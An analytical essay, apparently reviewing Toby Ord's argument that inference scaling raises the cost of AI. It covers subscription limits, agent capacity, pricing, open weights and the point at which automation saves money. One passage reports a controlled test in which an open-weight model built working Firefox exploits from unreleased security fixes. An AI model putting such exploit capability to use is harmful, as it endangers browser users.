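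Ord then considered an ordinary consumer with a $20 monthly subscription, which costs a little under $1 a day. If the next large improvement needed 1,000 times the inference, the same use would cost about $1,000 a day, which most people can't afford. Ord put the limit for most people at about $10 a day, or $3,650 a year, which is more than they spend on a computer and phone together. He could imagine them paying $30 a day, about the cost of owning a car, but only if they also used AI much more. Consumers could therefore pay for one tenfold increase in inference per query. After that, inference per query could grow only as fast as its price fell. Ord estimated that fall at about half an order of magnitude a year, so the remaining factor of 100 would take about four years, or less at the faster rates described earlier.

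Subscription prices have stayed within Ord's limit. OpenAI introduced a $200 monthly plan in December 2024. In 2025, Anthropic followed with plans costing up to $200 a month and Google with plans costing up to $250. These top prices come to between $6.60 and $8.20 a day. They show that some customers will pay about ten times the price of a basic plan, but many of them probably use AI for work. The prices also don't show how many people buy these plans.

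A daily limit of $10 would not allow much heavy reasoning on ordinary questions. At the price of GPT-6.2 Astra, it would buy about eight answers with 30,000 reasoning tokens each, and a $1 limit would not buy one. A subscription may include more, but the provider has to cover the difference. Customers who pay a fixed fee have no reason to save tokens, so a provider has to limit heavy use or choose the amount of reasoning for them.

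The same $10 buys much more if the AI does work that a person would otherwise charge for. At the cost ratio of about 3% in METR's software tasks, it buys the equivalent of almost three hours of a software engineer's work. Few consumers need that much programming every day, but many occasionally need something expensive. If an accountant would charge $300 for a tax return, the best budget for an AI that could do it reliably would be up to $39. Spread over a year, that is at most 11 cents a day. Ord's limit applies to a consumer's average spending, so it leaves room for a few costly tasks among many cheap queries.

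Ord accepted that business customers might be different and that some industrial users, such as programmers, might plausibly pay 100 or 1,000 times as much for the same number of queries to a somewhat better system, but he remained sceptical. He seems to have been too sceptical about programming. An engineer who costs $120 an hour and saves one hour a day with AI gets $120 of value a day, more than 100 times the daily price of a basic subscription. If an agent costs 3% as much as the engineer for the same work, eight extra hours of work a day would cost about $29.

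Actual use can far exceed Ord's consumer limit. The Bun project used $15,000 of inference a day, 1,500 times that limit, under one engineer's supervision. The project was exceptional and had unusually good tests, and Anthropic supplied the tokens. But Anthropic's accounts for the second quarter of 2026 also fit the critic's view, since inference took a smaller share of revenue than in 2025 even though paying customers gave the models much longer tasks.

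Ord and the critic are therefore mostly right about different uses. Ord's premise holds when a user asks the same kind of question and gets a somewhat better answer, because V hardly changes. The critic is right when the model can finish work it previously couldn't, because V then rises from almost nothing to as much as the cost of hiring a person to do it. The customer also needs to have such work and some way to check it. A company with a large software project and a good set of tests has both, but someone asking for relationship advice has neither.

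## Effects on the spread of AI and on the economy

Evidence from 2026 indicates that high cost per use often delays access to the newest AI abilities by a year or two, and that it has already changed how companies charge for AI. If all of Ord's premises held, the delay would be longer, and new abilities would exist for years before most people could afford them. But in the software work with the best data, inference costs so little compared with wages that making it free would hardly speed up adoption. Mistakes, and the time people spend finding them, are a bigger obstacle.

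### Fewer copies of each new model

Once a company has trained a model, it can run the model for customers on the chips it used for training. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has estimated that those chips could run millions of copies at once. If a new model needs 100 times as much inference per task, the same chips can complete only 1% as many tasks, as Ord points out, so a few million copies would in effect become a few tens of thousands.

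The company could instead keep all the copies and run each at a hundredth of the speed. Amodei put the speed of AI systems at 10 to 100 times that of a person, so the slowed copies would work at between a tenth of human speed and human speed. Either way, the model does a hundredth of the work per day and has less effect when it first comes out.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the world's chips could run. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so the estimate starts from projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027. It converts these into a number of chips and multiplies by the number of agents each chip can run at once. The result, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, is 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models. Working day and night, they would put in as many hours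 as 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States.

The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, which is 11 to 58 times the number of frontier agents they could run. Ord's effect is therefore real, although part of this gap may come from larger models rather than longer reasoning. If only a fifth of the chips served paying customers, frontier agents would still work as many hours as 28 to 140 million employees. A further hundredfold rise in inference per task would cut that to the equivalent of 0.3 to 1.4 million employees worldwide.

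New chips would gradually make up the loss. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* combines chip sales with an index of how well each chip serves agents. At 4.6-fold growth a year, capacity would recover from a hundredfold loss in three years. Raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold, and at that rate recovery would take almost five years. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that inference performance can improve much more than a chip's arithmetic speed suggests.

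### Human-level systems that cost more than people

Ord thought that if progress had continued to come from larger training runs, the first AI able to do a given job might have cost much less than a human worker. Its developer could have sold the work at a large profit, bought more chips with the money, and run more copies. Inference scaling weakens this feedback loop, because each tenfold increase in inference may make the system up to ten times as expensive to use. At first, the system may cost more than the people it could replace.

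Such a period would give researchers time to study the system, and governments a chance to see it demonstrated, before it transformed the economy. AI reaches human level in some tasks long before others, so Ord suggests comparing its cost with wages one job at a time.

Epoch AI accepts that these costs can be significant but doubts that they will last. In its example, copying the web interface of a complex economic model costs $50,000 with the first AI able to do it. If costs fall tenfold a year, the same work costs $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If a person would do it for $2,000, the AI becomes cheaper after 1.4 years, or after two years if costs fall only fivefold a year. In newer measurements covering five tests of mathematics, science and games, Epoch AI found costs falling about 13-fold a year, which would shorten the wait to 1.3 years.

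The length of this period has varied widely between tasks. It lasted about a year for o3's score on the ARC-AGI puzzles. It hardly existed for METR's software tasks, where successful attempts typically cost about 3% of the human price. On the NanoGPT speedrun, agents still cost more than people once a project went beyond a few thousand dollars. Even a year is useful to safety researchers and legislators, but it would make little difference to the economy over a decade.

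### Better answers for richer users

Anyone could once buy the best available language model assistant for about a dollar a day. In the Forethought essay, Ord compared this to Andy Warhol's remark that the president drinks the same Coca-Cola as everybody else. OpenAI ended this equal access when it began charging ten times as much for the version that used the most inference.

At the measured rates of cost decline, a user who can spend ten times as much gets each capability 1 to 1.4 years earlier, and one who can spend a hundred times as much gets it 2 to 3 years earlier. Poorer users eventually get each capability, but by then richer users already have the next one.

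*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series*, a forum post, accepts that logarithmic returns probably limit widespread adoption but considers a possible exception. A $100,000 query might solve a research problem that a $100 query could not. AI could then have large economic effects even if very few people could afford such queries, because the problem would need to be solved only once and everyone else could use the result without paying for the inference again. The attack on HAWK, which used about $100,000 of inference, fits this description.

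In *The Politics of Inference Scaling*, Leicht expects the political effects of the gap between affordable models and the best ones to depend more on how it looks than on its size. An affordable model may be nearly as good, but voters will still see that a small elite has access to something they can't buy. Groups that fear losing their jobs to AI could use this story effectively.

Leicht also sees a problem for countries with few chips. They could once rely on importing models, because running a model took much less computation than training it. If the best results need large amounts of inference, a country with a copy of the model but no data centres gets little from it. It also can't stockpile answers as it might stockpile oil. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China, leaving 18% for all other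 countries. Those countries can still buy answers from foreign providers, but only while the provider and its government allow it.

### Pricing and competition

A flat monthly fee works well for most software because a heavy user costs the seller little more than a light one. With AI agents, the gap in cost between heavy and light users is much larger. Peter Steinberger, who created the AI agent program OpenClaw, had a $1.3 million OpenAI bill for one month. The Next Web's *OpenClaw creator’s $1.3 million monthly OpenAI bill reveals the real cost* reports that Anthropic barred customers on its Pro and Max subscriptions from using OpenClaw and similar programs after concluding that flat fees could not cover agents that make thousands of requests a day.

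OpenAI made the opposite decision and let OpenClaw's 3.2 million users run agents through a $23 monthly subscription. If one subscriber in 10,000 used as much as Steinberger, average usage per subscriber would rise by $130 at list prices, more than five times the fee. OpenAI's costs are presumably lower than its list prices, but it would still need limits on heavy use.

Ord was therefore right that inference scaling would upset the old business model. He also suggested that by raising marginal costs it might leave more room for smaller companies, since low marginal costs favour a few large sellers. So far, the opposite seems more likely. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power had been growing about fourfold a year, and the world's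 roughly threefold. If both companies grew at OpenAI's rate and the world's growth stayed the same, their combined share would double in about two and a half years.

Large providers still have advantages when each query adds to costs. A provider with many customers can keep its chips more evenly busy and process more requests together, which lowers the cost of each request. It can also raise enough money to reserve chips years ahead, which a small company usually cannot do.

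### Free model weights

Open weights spare users the cost of training but not the cost of inference. In the first section's example, each query costs one cent for training and one cent for inference, so free weights save half the total. With 100 times the inference, the query costs $1.01 and free weights save only 1%. Ord concludes that open-weight models would matter somewhat less, both to ordinary users and as a danger if misused. Stealing a company's weights would become less attractive for the same reason.

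In October 2025, Ord added an exception for people who want only a few results. Someone seeking help with a chemical or biological weapon doesn't need to serve millions of queries and may be willing to spend heavily on one. Inference scaling increases this risk because it lets more models reach dangerous levels of ability.

A controlled test by Epoch AI in 2026 fits the exception. An open-weight model, GLM 5.3, analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users, identified the flaws they repaired, and built working attacks for six versions of Firefox. This cost about $1,000 per version, according to Bogaart and colleagues, which is far too expensive for an ordinary query but affordable for many criminals.

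### When automating a task saves money

Adding wages and set-up costs to the earlier formula, in which the AI tries each task first and a person takes over its failures, shows which jobs are worth automating. Let W be what a person would cost for the task, C the cost of the AI's attempt, s its chance of success, and t the time needed for checking as a fraction of the time needed to do the task. The company also pays a one-time cost I to connect the AI to its systems, which it spreads over N tasks. The average cost per task is

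C + t·W + (1 − s)·W + I/N

This is less than W when

C + I/N < (s − t)·W

An AI's attempt at a task costs the same whoever it replaces, so automation saves the most where wages are high. The table shows the lowest hourly wage at which automation saves money, excluding integration costs, for two inference costs per hour of human work. The first, $3.60, is the typical figure from METR's software tasks, and the second is $36.

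| Chance of success | Checking time | Break-even wage at $3.60 | Break-even wage at $36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | $4.50 | $45 |
| 50% | 20% | $12 | $120 |
| 50% | 45% | $72 | $720 |
| 50% | 50% | none | none |

In the first row, the AI is cheaper than both a $120-an-hour engineer and a $25-an-hour clerk. If inference costs ten times as much, the AI is still cheaper than the engineer but not the clerk. At the measured rates of price decline, the clerk's work then becomes worth automating 1 to 1.4 years later. In the last row, even free inference wouldn't make automation worthwhile, because checking the AI's work takes as much time as its successes save.

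Automation should therefore start with well-paid work that is easy to check, and spread to other work as inference gets cheaper and models get more reliable. Programming was a natural place to start, since engineers are expensive and tests can check much of the code. Other jobs may need more or less computation per hour than METR's tasks, so the wages in the table are only a guide. The formula also assumes that checking catches every mistake, so it leaves out the cost of mistakes that reach customers.

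Integration can easily cost more than inference. If connecting an AI to a company's records costs $50,000 and the company has 1,000 tasks for it, integration adds $50 per task. With 100,000 tasks, it adds 50 cents per task. AI may therefore take longer to reach small companies and rare tasks, even when inference is almost free.

Regulation can have a similar effect. A rule that requires a qualified person to review every result puts a lower limit on t, however good or cheap the model becomes. If using AI for a task is banned, the price of AI is irrelevant to that task.

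### Why company bills rose while prices fell

A company's AI bill is

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Only the last two factors determine the cost per task. If a company gives AI six times as many tasks and each costs half as much, its bill triples, but that isn't evidence for Ord's argument. A higher cost per task supports the argument only if the task is the same as before, or if the cost has risen relative to what a person would charge.

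Pylon, which makes customer-support software, faced an increase in its annual Anthropic bill from about $400,000 to $1.4 million in 2026. Murphy (2026), in *AI will get cheaper. Enterprise AI bills probably won’t*, attributes the increase to a change of plan rather than a surge in use. Once Pylon passed 150 users, it would have to leave a plan that included usage and pay the standard price for every token. Pylon responded by setting spending limits and requiring approval for extra use.

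At 150 users, the new bill is about $9,300 per person a year, or $37 per working day. If an employee costs $60 an hour, AI has to save that person 37 minutes a day to cover its cost. Many employees may save more than that, but while usage was included in the plan, they had no reason to avoid requests worth only a few cents. Spending limits can cut this low-value use without stopping the rest. Pylon's case shows that its earlier price was too low to last, but not that each task needed more computation.

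Murphy, who runs an AI translation company, expects bills to keep growing as companies give AI more work and more employees use it. Bills also grew when storage and bandwidth became cheaper, because people stored more data and watched more video. In the October issue of *The Epoch Brief*, Stewart (2026) reports that near-daily use of AI has more than doubled, while the price of a given level of performance has fallen faster than for any earlier transformative technology.

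Agents now account for much of the volume on some services. On OpenRouter, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens while people used 1.4 trillion, according to Downing (2026) in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. These totals don't measure the cost of a single task.

Koparkar (2026), in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, cites OpenRouter data showing that agentic work uses 15 times as many tokens as a simple chat request. But the agent also does more work. To research a company for an investor, it might search databases and news, have a second agent compare competitors, and then write a recommendation, while a chat request may only ask for a definition.

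The discount for stored text also makes the difference in cost smaller than the difference in tokens. If four-fifths of an agent's tokens cost a tenth of the normal price, using 15 times as many tokens costs only 4.2 times as much.

Gartner forecasts that the inference cost of an agentic workflow will rise more than fivefold through 2028. That increase would support Ord's argument if the workflow does the same task with fewer mistakes, but not if it takes on a task five times as large.

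Token use by OpenAI's researchers is better evidence for Ord. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* reports that they use about $600 of tokens a day each, and that some use more than $7,000. An engineer at $120 an hour costs $960 for an eight-hour day, so the average researcher's tokens cost almost two-thirds as much as the engineer, and the heaviest users' cost over seven times as much. For these users, inference is no longer a minor expense compared with wages. But the researchers may be running many agents on separate jobs, and OpenAI reports that they produce more code than ever, so the figures don't show that each job got more expensive. OpenAI also doesn't have to pay its own list prices.

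### Shortages and the price of frontier access

This kind of spending can't keep growing at its recent rate. Doubling every month would multiply it roughly 4,000-fold in a year, while the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold.

Tight supply has already made computation more expensive. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the price of an hour on a graphics processor had risen about 30% that year, and named OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes. However, each unit of computing power could do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier, according to Epoch's capacity figures. Together, the two measurements suggest that the same agent work still became about a quarter cheaper, although they cover different months.

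Newer chips may lower the cost further. Koparkar reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin system cuts the cost of tokens in agentic coding by a factor of 35 compared with the GB300 system. Nvidia measured its own product, and the new chips will take time to replace those already in data centres.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* describes a more serious compute shortage in which customers willing to pay would bid up the price of frontier models, while everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones. This would widen the gap between users, as Ord predicts, but everyday users would not necessarily lose any ability they had before, because small models improve quickly enough to match the current frontier soon.

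### How much cost holds adoption back

Comparing current costs with those under free inference can help show whether the price of inference limits adoption. Suppose an AI's attempt at a software task costs 3% of the human price, checking it costs 20%, and the AI succeeds half the time. If a person does the task whenever the AI fails, the average cost is 73% of the human price. Free inference would lower this to 70%. Raising the success rate from 50% to 60% would lower it to 63%, as would halving the checking time. In this example, the price of inference matters much less than reliability.

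Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work also suggest that unreliability limits automation. Its researchers gave frontier models realistic tasks from their jobs and graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to their own work. Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* reports that the models were reliable on well-defined tasks but failed in the more open-ended parts, which prevented full automation. A year earlier, in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) had similarly concluded that OpenAI had enough computing power for tens of millions of digital workers, but that these workers could do only a narrow set of tasks.

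Cost and reliability are partly linked, because a user can often pay for more inference to get a higher success rate. The table assumes Ord's typical slope of 30 points per tenfold increase in inference and leaves out the cost of checking. Costs are percentages of the human price.

| Spending on inference | Chance of success | Cost of human work on failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 50% | 50% | 53% |
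| 13% | 69% | 31% | 44% |
| 30% | 80% | 20% | 50% |

The total is lowest at about 13% of the human price, in line with the previous section's formula for the best budget. Cheaper inference would let a company at that point buy more reliability, though the company may describe its problem as unreliable AI. Recurring costs limit adoption here, as Ord argues, but they don't explain failures on tasks where extra inference brings almost no improvement, such as the medical questions in HealthBench.

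Overall, customers have not behaved as if cost tightly limits their use of AI. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, even as renting computing power became more expensive. This growth comes mainly from coding and other agentic work, so it provides little evidence about occupations where results are hard to check or where the law requires a person to approve them.

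By the end of 2027, AI providers could have more chips than suitable work for them. Li and Bye calculate that if a fifth of the projected computing power served customers at current prices, it would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, or $26,000 to $53,000 for every knowledge worker in the United States. If the leading developers' revenue keeps growing fivefold a year, it will reach only about $1 trillion, enough to pay for 19% to 38% of that capacity. Unless customers find much more work for agents, providers will have to cut prices or leave chips idle.
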